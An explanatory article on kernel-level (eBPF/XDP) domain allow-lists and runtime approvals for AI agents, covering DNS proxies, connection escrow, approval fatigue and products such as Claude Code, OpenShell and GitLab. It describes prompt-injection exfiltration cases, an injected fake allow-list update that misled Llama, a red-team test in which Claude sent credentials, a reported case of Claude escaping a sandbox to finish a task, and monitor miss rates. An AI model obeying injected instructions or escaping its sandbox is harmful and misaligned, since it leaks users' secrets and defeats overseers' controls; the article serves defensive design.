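# Runtime domain allow-lists for AI agents, enforced with eBPF and XDP

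## Agents, outbound connections and the filters placed on them

A runtime domain allow-list is a security control for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as shell commands or web services. It governs egress, the network traffic leaving the machine, container or virtual machine where the agent runs, and allows connections only to domains on a list. The list starts empty or nearly empty, and a person or a policy program adds domains as the agent needs them.

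The main purpose of these filters is to prevent exfiltration, the transfer of data to a party who should not have it. Agents are exposed to this because they read text written by strangers while they have access to their users' secrets. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions into a web page, code repository or tool output, and the model may follow them as if the user had typed them.

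A packet filter in the Linux kernel can enforce a domain allow-list. The filter can be built with eBPF, which runs small verified programs in the kernel, and XDP, an eBPF hook that runs when a network interface receives a packet. Domain allow-lists for agents and XDP packet filters both exist, but combining them with runtime approval is a design rather than a documented product, so measurements of one part do not apply to the whole system.

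### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build. The agent looks up the error message and opens a web page that mixes ordinary advice with an instruction to read the project's .env file (where developers often keep API keys) and send the contents to collect.example.net. The agent complies by running a command that opens an encrypted web connection to that server, which nobody has approved.

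The machine first needs an address for the name. Its stub resolver sends the question to a recursive resolver, which asks the root name servers, then the servers for .net, then the servers for example.net. Wicinski (2021) points out in *DNS Privacy Considerations* that in the simple form of this process the resolver repeats the full question each time, so even the root servers receive the complete name. Almost all of this traffic was unencrypted when Wicinski wrote, although encrypted DNS was spreading. An observer between the agent's machine and the recursive resolver can therefore usually read the name, and the resolver's operator can read it even if that path is encrypted. The recursive resolver is also a good place to observe lookups because stub resolvers typically keep no cache, so nearly every lookup reaches it. The few exceptions are lookups that applications answer from their own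 caches.

A domain lookup can itself send data out before any connection exists, because the domain name is text that can travel as far as the domain owner's name servers. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published by NVIDIA's AI Red Team in January 2026, recommends limiting agents to designated, trusted resolvers. This prevents the leak only if the resolver also refuses names outside the allow-list, since an ordinary resolver forwards queries for any name.

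The answer to the lookup contains one or more IP addresses and a time to live (TTL), the period for which the machine may reuse them. The headers of later packets hold addresses and port numbers but no domain name, so a filter that reads only headers needs another component to have recorded which name led to which address. An address also doesn't identify a single service. As Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026) note in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, many servers host several domains on one address, and a single provider may handle traffic for many unrelated sites.

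To open the connection, the agent's machine sends a short TCP packet to port 443 of the server's address. An observer on the host or the network can read both addresses and both ports. The packet contains no part of the secret, so a filter that drops it ends the attempt with nothing disclosed beyond the lookup. (QUIC, a newer transport that some web traffic uses, merges this stage with the next.)

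The client then starts a handshake in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Its first message, the ClientHello, normally includes Server Name Indication (SNI), the host name in plain text, so that a server with many sites can present the right certificate. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, which leaves SNI as the main readable sign of where the connection is going. However, the client software fills in the SNI field, so the name may not match the actual destination.

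Even that sign is becoming less dependable. The standard that Rescorla and colleagues published in March 2026 defines Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), in which the client prepares two ClientHellos. It encrypts the inner one, which contains the real host name, under a public key that the provider publishes, typically through DNS. The outer one carries the encrypted inner one and has innocuous values in the sensitive fields. An observer can tell which provider the client has contacted but not which of the sites it hosts. Rescorla and colleagues concede that the name may still appear in an unencrypted DNS query, so an operator who runs the agent's resolver can still see the name when SNI no longer reveals it.

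The .env file leaves the machine only after the TLS handshake. The client sends it in a web request whose path, headers and body are encrypted, so an outside observer can record the size, timing and destination of the packets but cannot read the keys in the file. A content-based control, which decides by what outgoing traffic contains, therefore has to read the traffic either inside the sandbox before encryption or at a proxy that performs TLS termination, which means decrypting the connection, reading it and encrypting it again towards the server. A rule about destinations needs no decryption, but it cannot tell a harmless request from a leak to the same server.

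### eBPF: a program, a hook and a map

These packets all pass through a kernel, the core of an operating system, so the kernel is a natural place for a filter. Developers used to extend the Linux kernel mainly by changing its source or writing a kernel module, and a bug in either can crash the whole machine. eBPF programs are more restricted. A developer writes a small program, usually in a limited form of C, and compiles it to bytecode. A privileged process then loads the bytecode into the kernel from user space, where ordinary programs run.

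Before the kernel accepts an eBPF program, its verifier analyses the paths that execution could take. It checks that the program finishes, stays within the memory it may use, and calls only the kernel functions open to it. The kernel rejects programs that fail and usually translates those that pass into native machine instructions, so the filter runs at close to the speed of ordinary compiled code. The verifier protects the kernel but does not check the filter's policy, so a filter that lets every packet through can still pass verification.

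A loaded program runs only after a process attaches it to a hook, a defined point in the kernel. XDP is one hook. Traffic control has others for incoming and outgoing packets, and some hooks run the program when a process in a chosen group opens a connection. At a packet hook, the kernel runs the program once for each packet, gives it access to the packet's bytes, and acts on the return value, which might mean "pass" or "drop".

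An eBPF program's local variables vanish after each run, so it keeps lasting data in a BPF map, a table in kernel memory that the program reads and a user-space program can update. The simplest map for an allow-list uses the permitted IP addresses as keys. The filter looks up each packet's destination address in the map and drops the packet if the address is missing. When someone approves a new domain, a user-space process adds the domain's addresses to the map. The filter applies the change from the next packet onwards, without being reloaded or interrupting other connections.

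In the example above, the filter would drop the opening TCP packet because the map would have no entry for the address of collect.example.net, unless an approved site shared that address. Any process that can write to the map can approve destinations. Linux normally allows only privileged processes to write to the map or load network filters. The protection fails if the agent's sandbox has those privileges on the kernel that runs the filter.

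### A misled agent and hostile code

Two threat models matter here, and a filter that copes with the first may be useless against the second.

In the first case, hostile input misleads an agent whose model and tools work as designed. The attacker supplies only text. The coding agent in the example fits this case. It uses an ordinary command, the resolver named in the machine's settings, and an SNI field that names the real destination, so a control can mostly rely on what the client sends.

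In the second case, hostile code has full control inside the sandbox and may run as root, the account with every privilege there. It can ignore the configured resolver and construct its own packets, so neither its DNS lookups nor its SNI is good evidence of where a connection goes. The destination address is harder to fake, because a packet with the wrong address does not reach the attacker's server, but the address may belong to a provider that relays traffic for many customers.

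The first case can easily become the second, because a coding agent writes and runs programs as part of its job. An injected instruction can lead it to download and run the attacker's code. An agent may also try to get past its limits with no attacker present. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that Claude has escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

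Both threat models assume that three things can be trusted, though each is open to doubt: the kernel that runs the filter, the host machine that manages the sandbox, and the person or program that approves destinations.

How well a filter resists attack depends largely on which kernel runs it. Containers and most lightweight sandboxes share the host's kernel, and NVIDIA warns that code inside them can attack it directly. A virtual machine has its own kernel. An attacker with root in the guest can tamper with a filter in the guest's kernel, but would have to break out of the virtual machine to reach one in the host's kernel. For example, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, uses a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms around it. Anthropic counts two that would survive an attacker with root inside the virtual machine.

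Attackers can also compromise the host. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a flaw in runc, the software that starts many containers. The flaw, since patched, let a crafted container escape to the host's file system.

On the approving component, Rashidi finds that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes a trustworthy author who specified the policy correctly, and that none of the papers studies what happens when the policy is wrong. Anthropic's experience also points to this component. The allow-list proxy it had written itself failed, while its hypervisor and other long-established isolation software held up.

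### Why the check belongs outside the agent

An allow-list can also be written into the model's instructions, where it is weakest. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a concert-ticket chatbot with a single tool for fetching web addresses. They listed the permitted addresses in its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every direct request for a forbidden address on all seven models they tested. They then planted a concert review containing the false claim that the list now included an internal administrative page. Llama 3.3 70B fetched the page in all ten trials, and the other six models never did.

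Without the written list, a planted review had worked on Llama in six of ten trials. The rule may have made Llama more vulnerable by giving the attacker something to pretend to update, though the planted text also differed between the two set-ups. On GPT-oss 120B, adding the list cut the success rate from five in ten to none. The test was small, with ten consecutive trials in one conversation for each model, and it targeted an internal page rather than an outside server, so it does not measure the rate of exfiltration. Still, the difference between the models is a good reason not to rely on a written instruction as a security boundary.

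Training makes models harder to mislead, but not safe to rely on alone. Anthropic puts the success rate of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. Some attacks also give the model nothing suspicious to detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that mixed routine set-up steps with an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came through the user, not a web page, so defences that judge an action by what the user wants could not detect the attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in such a case: a block on the outgoing request, and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach.

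A check in the agent's own application is more robust than an instruction because it is ordinary code. The application can inspect a command before running it, but NVIDIA observes that once another process has started, the application can neither see nor control what that process does. For example, a command to run a project's tests looks harmless, but the test scripts can open any connection they like. Rules that judge commands by their text are also easy to bypass. Rashidi reports a study that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub and found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Those lists cover forbidden commands rather than permitted destinations, so the figures are little evidence about domain allow-lists.

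Timing is also a problem, because a check inside an application takes effect only when the application reaches it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users whether they trust a project before working in it. Rashidi describes a flaw, fixed in version 2.0.65, that let a malicious repository send out data, including API keys, before the user had answered. An operator can start a filter on the host before the agent starts.

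Operating-system controls cover every process in the sandbox, however it started. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this arrangement for Claude Code. Sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a socket to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the domain and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic acknowledges that a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and that a persuasive injected prompt or a careless click can lead it to run a command unconfined, which bypasses the proxy's filter.

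Network restrictions also depend on file restrictions. Anthropic argues that an agent that can change any file could escape the sandbox and so gain network access. NVIDIA likewise treats egress control as mandatory, along with blocking writes outside the workspace and changes to configuration files.

The drawback of filtering packets outside the agent is that the filter has no record of what the user asked for. It reads only addresses, ports and perhaps a host name. If the developer had approved collect.example.net that morning for a legitimate upload, the filter would have let the .env file through.

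## What a runtime approval grants, and for how long

A runtime approval usually covers more than the connection that prompted it. When a developer lets an agent reach a domain, every other program in the sandbox may also be able to send any data there for as long as the sandbox runs. How well an allow-list protects against exfiltration depends largely on what its approvals cover and how long they last.

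### From a blocked connection to a permission

Just-in-time approval means that someone decides on a destination when the agent first needs it, not in advance. The process has five steps:

1. The filter denies the connection because no rule permits it.
2. The system reports the attempt, ideally with the host, port and program.
3. A person, a policy program or a model decides.
4. If the answer is yes, a trusted process installs the permission, for example by adding addresses to a BPF map.
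5. The permission expires, or someone revokes it.

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* documents a version of this process in OpenShell, the company's open-source sandbox for agents. When OpenShell refuses a web request that it can read, it returns an error listing the host, port, program, method and path. The agent drafts a rule to permit the request and submits it to an address inside the sandbox. A developer outside the sandbox then reviews the draft. If the developer approves it, OpenShell loads the rule without a restart and the agent can retry the request once. A developer who rejects the draft can give a reason, for instance that the rule should cover only the documentation folder, and the agent can then write a narrower one.

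A misled agent could draft its own permission and the argument for it. To address this, NVIDIA has the developer approve the structured rule, with the agent's rationale only as background. The feature is off by default.

With a fixed list, someone chooses the allowed destinations before the run, and connections to any others fail. Both fixed lists and just-in-time approvals can create a standing rule, which covers every matching connection for as long as the rule is loaded. Most just-in-time approvals do create one. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Connection Escrow*, reviewed the existing kernel-level controls for agents and found that all those that enforce a policy use standing rules. Claude Code and OpenShell, which use proxies, also approve destinations rather than single connections. The closest older tool is OpenSnitch, a desktop firewall that holds each new connection while it asks the user.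 It applies a default answer after 15 seconds and offers a "once" option.

Revoking a rule does not necessarily end the connections it allowed. If a control checks connections only when they open, existing ones can continue. OpenShell therefore closes connections that began under the old rules whenever its network rules change. An XDP filter would not need this step because it checks every packet against the map.

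### What a grant can limit

Suppose a developer approves docs.example.com so that the agent can read a library's documentation. The same host also accepts bug reports with attachments. An hour later, the agent reads an injected instruction and uploads the project's .env file there. The table shows how much each limit on the approval would help.

| Limit | Narrow version | Would it stop the upload? |
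|---|---|---|
| Name | One exact host, no wildcard | Only if uploads go to another host |
| Port | Port 443 alone | No, because reading and uploading both use it |
| Program | One named program | Only if another program makes the upload |
| Task | The job that needed the documentation | Only if the upload belongs to another job |
| Duration | Ten minutes | Yes here, but not if the upload came sooner |
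| Number of connections | One | Only if the upload needs a new connection |

Anthropic missed a similar risk in its own products, where a file-upload route on its API domain could be used to send data out. According to InfoQ (2026), every approved service becomes part of an agent's attack surface, and an agent, unlike conventional software, can work out unintended uses for it.

The easiest improvement is to approve exact domain names. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that broad domains such as github.com can open paths for exfiltration. A wildcard is broader still, because it covers hosts nobody has reviewed and may permit DNS lookups that carry data out.

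Limiting an approval to particular programs takes more care. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, OpenShell allows a connection only if the destination and the calling program appear in the same rule. But every program in a rule can reach every destination in it. If a rule lets the package installer pip reach a package registry, and a developer adds the download tool curl and a second host, curl could also reach the registry and pip could also reach the second host. OpenShell rejects an update that would grant these extra pairs without declaring them. Even a correct rule offers little protection if it names a general-purpose program, since curl can upload files as well as fetch documentation. A packet filter has a more basic problem, because packet headers do not identify the program that sent the packet.

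The kernel has no direct equivalent of a task, but an operator can approximate one by creating a new sandbox for each job and discarding the approvals along with the sandbox. A limit on the number of connections is easier to express, but web clients often reuse a connection for several requests. Gopalakrishna demonstrated the problem with a harmless read followed by a hostile upload on the same connection.

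Limiting the type of request fits the case best. OpenShell has a read-only setting for web services that permits the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally fetch information, and blocks POST and PUT, which normally send it. This control depends on the content of the request, so OpenShell's proxy must terminate TLS to apply it, and a packet filter cannot apply it. A read-only rule can still let data out, because the address in a GET request can carry it. Operators can narrow the rule further by path and query parameter, but an asterisk in an OpenShell pattern also matches slashes, so a pattern that seems to cover one folder may cover everything beneath it.

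### What existing products grant

Claude Code starts with no approved domains, so its proxy prompts the user about each new one. If the user approves, Claude Code adds the host to the user's allowed list, and later commands can reach it too. Gopalakrishna describes the permission as lasting for the session. It covers all sandboxed shell commands, so it doesn't limit which program connects or what that program sends. An administrator can turn the prompts off, and Claude Code then blocks every domain outside the organisation's own list.

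Permission to run a command unsandboxed is far broader than permission to reach one host, because it lifts all network limits for that command. Claude may ask for it when retrying a command that failed in the sandbox. Anthropic provides a setting that disables these retries, and an organisation that relies on the domain list has good reason to use it.

OpenShell's approvals have a clearer end. An approved destination stays open until the operator destroys the sandbox, and a new sandbox starts from the baseline policy. NVIDIA advises operators to use these approvals for one-off needs instead of widening the policy permanently. NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* describes a screen where operators can review blocked requests, with the host, port and program for each, and the method and path where available. The screen also has a key that approves every pending request at once,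 after a confirmation, which would defeat the purpose of the review if operators used it habitually.

On GitLab, a platform for storing and building code, the permitted domains are set before the agent starts. GitLab's agents can run as unattended automated jobs, so a request for approval might go unanswered. Each project lists its permitted domains in a configuration file, and changes to that file go through the same protections and reviews as changes to code, according to *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows*. GitLab reads the file only from the project's default branch, according to *Agent configuration file syntax*, so an agent that edits the list on its own working branch gets no extra access unless someone merges the change.

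GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes two levels of central control. Projects can add domains to the administrator's allow-list in flexible mode, but only to the list of blocked domains in strict mode. GitLab also offers a list of more than 100 domains for package registries and development tools, including github.com and the storage services of Google and Amazon. It warns that enabling this list could let data out. The list is off by default, but it shows that an allow-list covering a coding agent's ordinary needs can grant broad access.

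### Connection escrow: approving one connection at a time

With connection escrow, Gopalakrishna tries to tie an approval to the exact connection it permits. Under a standing rule, a program can use the approval of one connection to open a second, different one. Escrow instead holds each connection in the kernel until a separate service decides whether to allow it.

The prototype supervises agents in Kubernetes, which runs containers in groups called pods. When a process in a supervised pod tries to open a TCP connection, an eBPF program on a cgroup hook runs before any packet exists. It records the intended destination and redirects the connection to a local process called the interceptor. The kernel gives each socket (a program's end of a connection) a unique number that the agent cannot choose. The interceptor uses this number to recover the original destination and identify the program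 and pod. It also waits up to 150 milliseconds to read the first bytes the agent tries to send (the ClientHello, on an encrypted connection), without forwarding anything yet.

The interceptor sends the details to a verifier, which runs in a separate container and has its own signing key. The verifier applies the operator's policy and returns a signed verdict containing the socket number, an expiry time, and a hash of the destination and first bytes. The interceptor releases the connection only if the signature is valid, the details match, and the verdict is neither expired nor already used. If no valid approval arrives by the deadline, the interceptor resets the connection, and a late approval has no effect. The agent cannot ask for its own approval, because its connections to the verifier also need approval and the verifier always refuses them.

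An operator can require a person's approval for connections to some destinations. The deadline still applies, so if it is long enough for a person to respond, the agent waits that long when nobody does. An XDP filter could not pause a connection this way because it can only pass, drop or redirect a packet. However, a client that gets no reply normally resends its opening packet after about a second, so the connection could still succeed if approval came quickly.

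Single-use verdicts do not by themselves solve the documentation case, because the policy behind them may be a standing one. If that policy permits docs.example.com, the verifier will sign one verdict for the reading and another for the upload. Rules can also cover methods and paths, but the verifier can read those only in unencrypted requests. If the operator sends every connection to that host to a person, the person can refuse the upload, but must decide from little more than the program and host name. The design has a stronger claim to preventing anyone from reusing, altering or redirecting an approval after the verifier has given it.

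The prototype passed all 36 checks that Gopalakrishna ran. In some, the agent tried to reach a forbidden destination directly or through a child process, and the destination received nothing. In others, the interceptor received forged, expired or reused verdicts, or verdicts for another connection. In one, the verifier was stopped, and the interceptor then refused even permitted destinations. In another, a connection got no answer, and the interceptor reset it after 1,001 milliseconds, against a deadline of 1,000. A fallback version built on iptables, Linux's older firewall tool, passed the 33 checks that apply to it.

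Across 200 sequential connections, the median hold was 4.3 milliseconds and the 95th percentile was 6.8. The round trip to the verifier took the largest share, 2.2 milliseconds, while identifying the process took 0.9 milliseconds and evaluating the policy took 24 microseconds. These tests ran over loopback, the machine's connection to itself, so they exclude network delay. The median hold was 18 milliseconds when six pods on a single-node Kubernetes cluster opened 100 connections each, and 32 milliseconds on loopback with 16 agents at once. Gopalakrishna attributes the slowdown under load mostly to the interceptor, a single Python process that shared two processors with the agents. Even these delays are short compared with tool calls that take hundreds of milliseconds or more.

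The evidence is still thin. One independent researcher designed the system, wrote the 36 checks and ran them, so the checks would not include an attack the researcher did not think of. The prototype handles only IPv4, and it blocks UDP traffic other than DNS queries to the cluster's own resolver. A pod that starts before the programs are in place can make its first connection unsupervised. The hold begins after the DNS lookup and ends once the interceptor releases the connection, unless the operator adds an experimental content gate. The timings are for a hook that runs once per connection, so they cannot predict the overhead of an XDP filter, which runs once per packet.

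### When the sandbox or the verifier is missing

Connection escrow fails closed, meaning it denies traffic when the deciding or enforcing component is missing, late or broken. By default, Claude Code instead displays a warning and runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox cannot start because software is missing or the platform is unsupported. Anthropic offers a setting that makes this a hard failure, intended for organisations that require the sandbox as a security measure.

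GitLab has the same default. Its jobs rely on Anthropic's sandbox software, and if that software is absent or lacks the necessary privileges, the job runs with no network restrictions from GitLab. The administrator's domain list is then not enforced, and a warning to that effect appears in the log. An administrator can make the job fail instead by selecting "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable".

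With this option, GitLab checks for a command with the right name, but a project that supplies its own container image or set-up script controls which program has that name. GitLab concedes that the option cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. For jobs that run without the sandbox, it recommends a firewall on the host or a network policy in the cluster. Both are outside the job's container, so they don't depend on what the project installs.

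When a faulty policy reaches a running sandbox, OpenShell by default denies new connections and closes existing ones until a valid policy arrives. Operators can have it keep the last valid policy instead, so that agents can continue working. That is reasonable if the faulty update was meant to add a domain, but less so if it was meant to remove one, because the domain stays open. A removed domain can also stay open under the default setting if OpenShell catches the error before distributing the update, because the old policy remains active. An operator who revokes access in an emergency therefore needs to confirm that the new policy has loaded.

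### Who should decide

NVIDIA's security testers want a person to approve every action that would otherwise break the sandbox's limits, including network connections. "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control," NVIDIA writes, because one legitimate approval opens the way to later abuse, as in the documentation case. Claude Code's approvals fall short of this standard, and so do those of NVIDIA's own OpenShell, although discarding the sandbox after each job would narrow the gap.

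People stop reading what they approve, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. A single package installation can open dozens of connections, and a developer who has to approve each one will probably examine the last less closely than the first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the requests were presumably harmless.

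Anthropic also reports a more direct test, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real developer, so they may have been less careful than usual. The prompts also concerned commands, not domains. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect from fatigue, and it is a serious problem for any design that requires approval for every connection.

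People also respond to frequent prompts by granting standing permissions. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A strict rule that leads users to do this may protect them less than a looser rule they would tolerate.

NVIDIA acknowledges that users may start approving requests out of habit, and recommends tight allow-lists for routine destinations so that users rarely need to approve requests manually. It also wants organisations to maintain blocklists that users cannot override. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, which supports replacing prompts with preset limits. That figure covers all permission prompts, not just those about domains, and it does not show that people read the remaining ones more carefully.

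A fixed policy isn't subject to approval fatigue, and an injected prompt cannot change its decisions. But someone has to anticipate what the agent will need, and the policy cannot assess whether an upload to a permitted host makes sense. A model can attempt that assessment. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, uses a second model to check actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier, and most injected text never reaches it.

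In the study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial exfiltration attempts and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and the set of real cases is small.

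In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. A standing rule has the same weakness, since it applies an earlier approval to later actions. Unlike a domain list, though, the classifier can draw distinctions within a single site. Anthropic has added a check on whether the repository about to receive code is public, private or trusted, and all three kinds may be on github.com.

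Fixed policy should probably handle routine and forbidden destinations, with a model screening the rest and people deciding the few cases that remain unclear. Gopalakrishna likewise suggests holding only ambiguous connections for a person. Auto mode already asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the run if no user is present.

It may also help to ask people to approve domains at the planning stage. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may have nothing to do with security, but a developer might still be more likely to notice an odd domain in a short list within a plan than in a prompt that follows dozens of others.

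## From an approved domain name to addresses a filter can match

A developer approves a domain name such as docs.example.com, but packets identify their destination by an IP address such as 198.51.100.10. To enforce the approval, the system has to translate the name into IP addresses and update the translation when those addresses change.

The addresses behind a domain name used to change less often, and *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) partly attributes the shift to content delivery networks (CDNs), which keep copies of websites on servers around the world. A CDN answers each DNS query with an address chosen for the user's location, so the name identifies the service and the address is only a temporary route to it. Even one machine can get different answers seconds apart. In Depot's *Now available egress filtering for GitHub Actions runners*, back-to-back lookups of api.github.com return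 140.82.114.6, then 140.82.113.6.

If the filter looked up the name separately from the agent, it could permit one address while the agent tried another. Some firewalls work this way. Palo Alto Networks' *Next-Generation Firewall* documentation describes looking up each listed name every two seconds while the answers are changing, then at intervals that double up to the longest TTL. The firewall keeps the first 100 addresses for a name and ignores the rest. That is enough for a service with a few addresses, but if a CDN chose at random from 4,000, about 39 in 40 of the agent's connections would fail.

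Depot, which runs automated build jobs, avoids the mismatch by writing the address it has looked up into the machine's hosts file, where programs look before they query DNS. A fixed address will rarely cause problems for a build job that lasts a few minutes, but a long agent session could lose access to a service if the service's operator retired the address.

### The DNS proxy method

The usual solution is to fill the filter's map from the agent's own lookups. A DNS proxy, a resolver placed between the agent and the internet, handles every query in five steps:

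1. The system redirects all DNS queries from the sandbox to the proxy, and the packet filter blocks other resolvers.
2. The proxy compares the name with the allow-list and refuses the query if the name is missing.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy forwards the query to an ordinary resolver and waits for the answer.
4. The proxy writes each address in the answer to the BPF map, with an expiry time based on the TTL.
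5. The proxy returns the answer to the program that asked.

The program then connects to an address the filter already permits. An address from anywhere else, such as one written into a script, normally has no entry, so the filter drops the connection.

Step 4 must come before step 5 because a program can send its first packet almost as soon as it has the address. If the map were not ready, the filter would drop that packet. Nothing would leak, but the developer would see occasional delays with no obvious cause while TCP resent the packet.

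Cilium, networking software for Kubernetes clusters, follows this order, and its developers found that the wait could become long. Callendrello and Wicki (2024) explain in *CFP-28427* that Cilium gave every new address its own security identity and copied that identity to all the relevant policy maps, and sometimes to a separate web proxy, before releasing the DNS answer. Updating the proxy could take up to 100 milliseconds, and one lookup could need several updates. They proposed labelling each address with the domain rule it matched, so that a new address under an existing rule would usually need only one map write. An allow-list keyed by address is simpler and needs one write per address from the start.

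The proxy also needs a limit on how long it holds an answer. Cilium's limit is configurable and defaults to 100 milliseconds. If the map update takes longer, the program gets its answer before the map is ready and may lose its first packet. This delays the connection but doesn't let disallowed traffic through.

The expiry time is best stored in the map beside the address, so the kernel program can check it against the clock for each packet. If a user-space process had to delete expired entries instead, a crash in that process would leave their addresses allowed.

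Where the proxy runs depends on how much the operator trusts the sandbox. Blacksmith, another company that runs build jobs, keeps its DNS proxy on the host because it assumes that code inside its virtual machines is hostile and can become root there. Its proxy only labels traffic with domain names, but the same reasoning applies even more strongly to one that blocks traffic. The proxy can also forward queries from the host, as Cilium does, so the sandbox needs no route of its own to an outside resolver.

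### Refusing a name before looking it up

The proxy has to refuse lookups for unapproved names before forwarding them, because a lookup can itself carry data out. If it checked the list only after resolving a name, the data would already have left, even if the filter then blocked the connection.

Operators can easily miss this in Cilium because it has separate rules for lookups and connections. An example in Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* allows connections only to my-remote-service.com but allows DNS queries for any name. Cilium's *Layer 3 Examples* presents a similar policy as a way to collect DNS data without blocking any requests. Allowing every lookup may be acceptable for an ordinary web service, but an agent's lookup rule should be as narrow as its connection rule. Cilium's lookup rules also match only the name, not the record type. A stricter proxy for agents could forward only the record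 types their programs need.

BeyondTrust, a security company, reported in March 2026 that AWS's code interpreter for agents allowed outside DNS lookups in its sandbox mode. AWS replied that the behavior was intended and recommended a different network mode to customers who need full isolation.

The proxy also shouldn't look up a name to help the developer decide whether to approve it. Showing the server's address or country in the prompt would require a lookup, so the developer has to decide from the name and whatever the system has recorded about the request.

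The reply a DNS proxy sends when it blocks a name can also matter. By default, Cilium sends REFUSED, the DNS code for a server that declines to answer. In a Kubernetes pod, a program looking up cilium.io may first try the name with a local suffix added. If the proxy refuses that attempt, some common container images treat the whole lookup as failed and never try the plain name, according to Cilium. Cilium can instead reply that the name does not exist, and the program then tries the next form. However, some software caches such replies, so a retry just after an approval could fail.

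### A timeline for one approval

Suppose the agent needs docs.example.com, which nobody has approved, and the developer takes 20 seconds to respond to the approval prompt. The domain rotates between two IP addresses, and its DNS records have a TTL of 60 seconds.

| Time | Event | Addresses the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A command looks up the name. The proxy refuses and notifies the developer. | None |
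| 20 s | The developer approves the name. | None |
| 25 s | The agent retries. The proxy receives 198.51.100.10, writes it to the map and then returns it. | 198.51.100.10 until 85 s |
| 26 s | The command connects and starts a download. | 198.51.100.10 until 85 s |
| 50 s | A second command looks up the name and gets 198.51.100.24. | 198.51.100.10 until 85 s, 198.51.100.24 until 110 s |
| 85 s | The first entry expires. | 198.51.100.24 until 110 s |
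| 110 s | The second entry expires. | None |

The approval at 20 seconds adds the name to the list, but no address opens until the agent looks up the name again. At 110 seconds, no address is open but the name is still approved, so the next lookup will open an address again. The TTL limits how long an address can stay open for a name, and the developer's decision determines how long the name stays on the list.

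The filter has to keep both addresses open between seconds 50 and 85. The service now sends new visitors to 198.51.100.24, but the first command may reuse the older answer until its TTL runs out.

The proxy refuses the first query because the program that sent it would stop waiting before an answer arrived at 20 seconds. By default, the resolver in glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, waits five seconds for a reply and makes two attempts. With one DNS server configured, the lookup fails after about ten seconds, and the command may have a shorter limit of its own. The proxy can hold the query if a policy program decides in milliseconds, but if a person decides, the proxy has to refuse the query and the lookup has to be retried after approval.

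An agent whose lookup is refused learns little about why it failed. In lawrencegripper's *eBPF CGroup Outbound Firewall*, when a lookup is blocked, curl reports only that it could not resolve the host. An agent could reasonably mistake this for a typo or an outage and start trying other sites. The system should therefore send the agent a separate message saying that the name is awaiting approval, much as OpenShell returns an explanation when it denies a web request.

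### Working systems

The closest match to this method is CodeCargo's *CargoWall* (2026), an open-source firewall for GitHub Actions, the GitHub service that runs automated build jobs. CodeCargo first built it to keep language-model agents away from untrusted domains. CargoWall runs a DNS proxy on the job's machine, checks each name against a list and copies the resulting addresses into a longest-prefix-match map. Such a map can hold ranges as well as single addresses, and a lookup returns the most specific match. An eBPF program on the TC hook then checks each outgoing packet's address, protocol and port.

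CargoWall also uses cgroup hooks to record which process opened each connection. This gives its logs the program name, which packet headers lack. An audit mode logs connections without blocking them, which could help a team draft its first list. The operator writes that list into the job's configuration before the run, so there is no runtime approval. CargoWall runs entirely inside the machine it protects, so hostile code with root there could interfere with it.

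GitHub built its own filter for a different problem, which it described in April 2026. Its deployment scripts sometimes depended on github.com, so an outage of the site could also block the repair. Engineers could not cut the servers off from github.com, because the same servers were handling customers' traffic. They put only the deployment script into a control group and attached eBPF programs to that group. One program redirects the script's DNS queries to a local proxy, and another examines its outgoing packets. The proxy checks each name and passes its decision to the packet program through BPF maps. The system also matches the ID number in each DNS query to a process, so it can log the exact command behind a blocked lookup. It went live after a six-month rollout.

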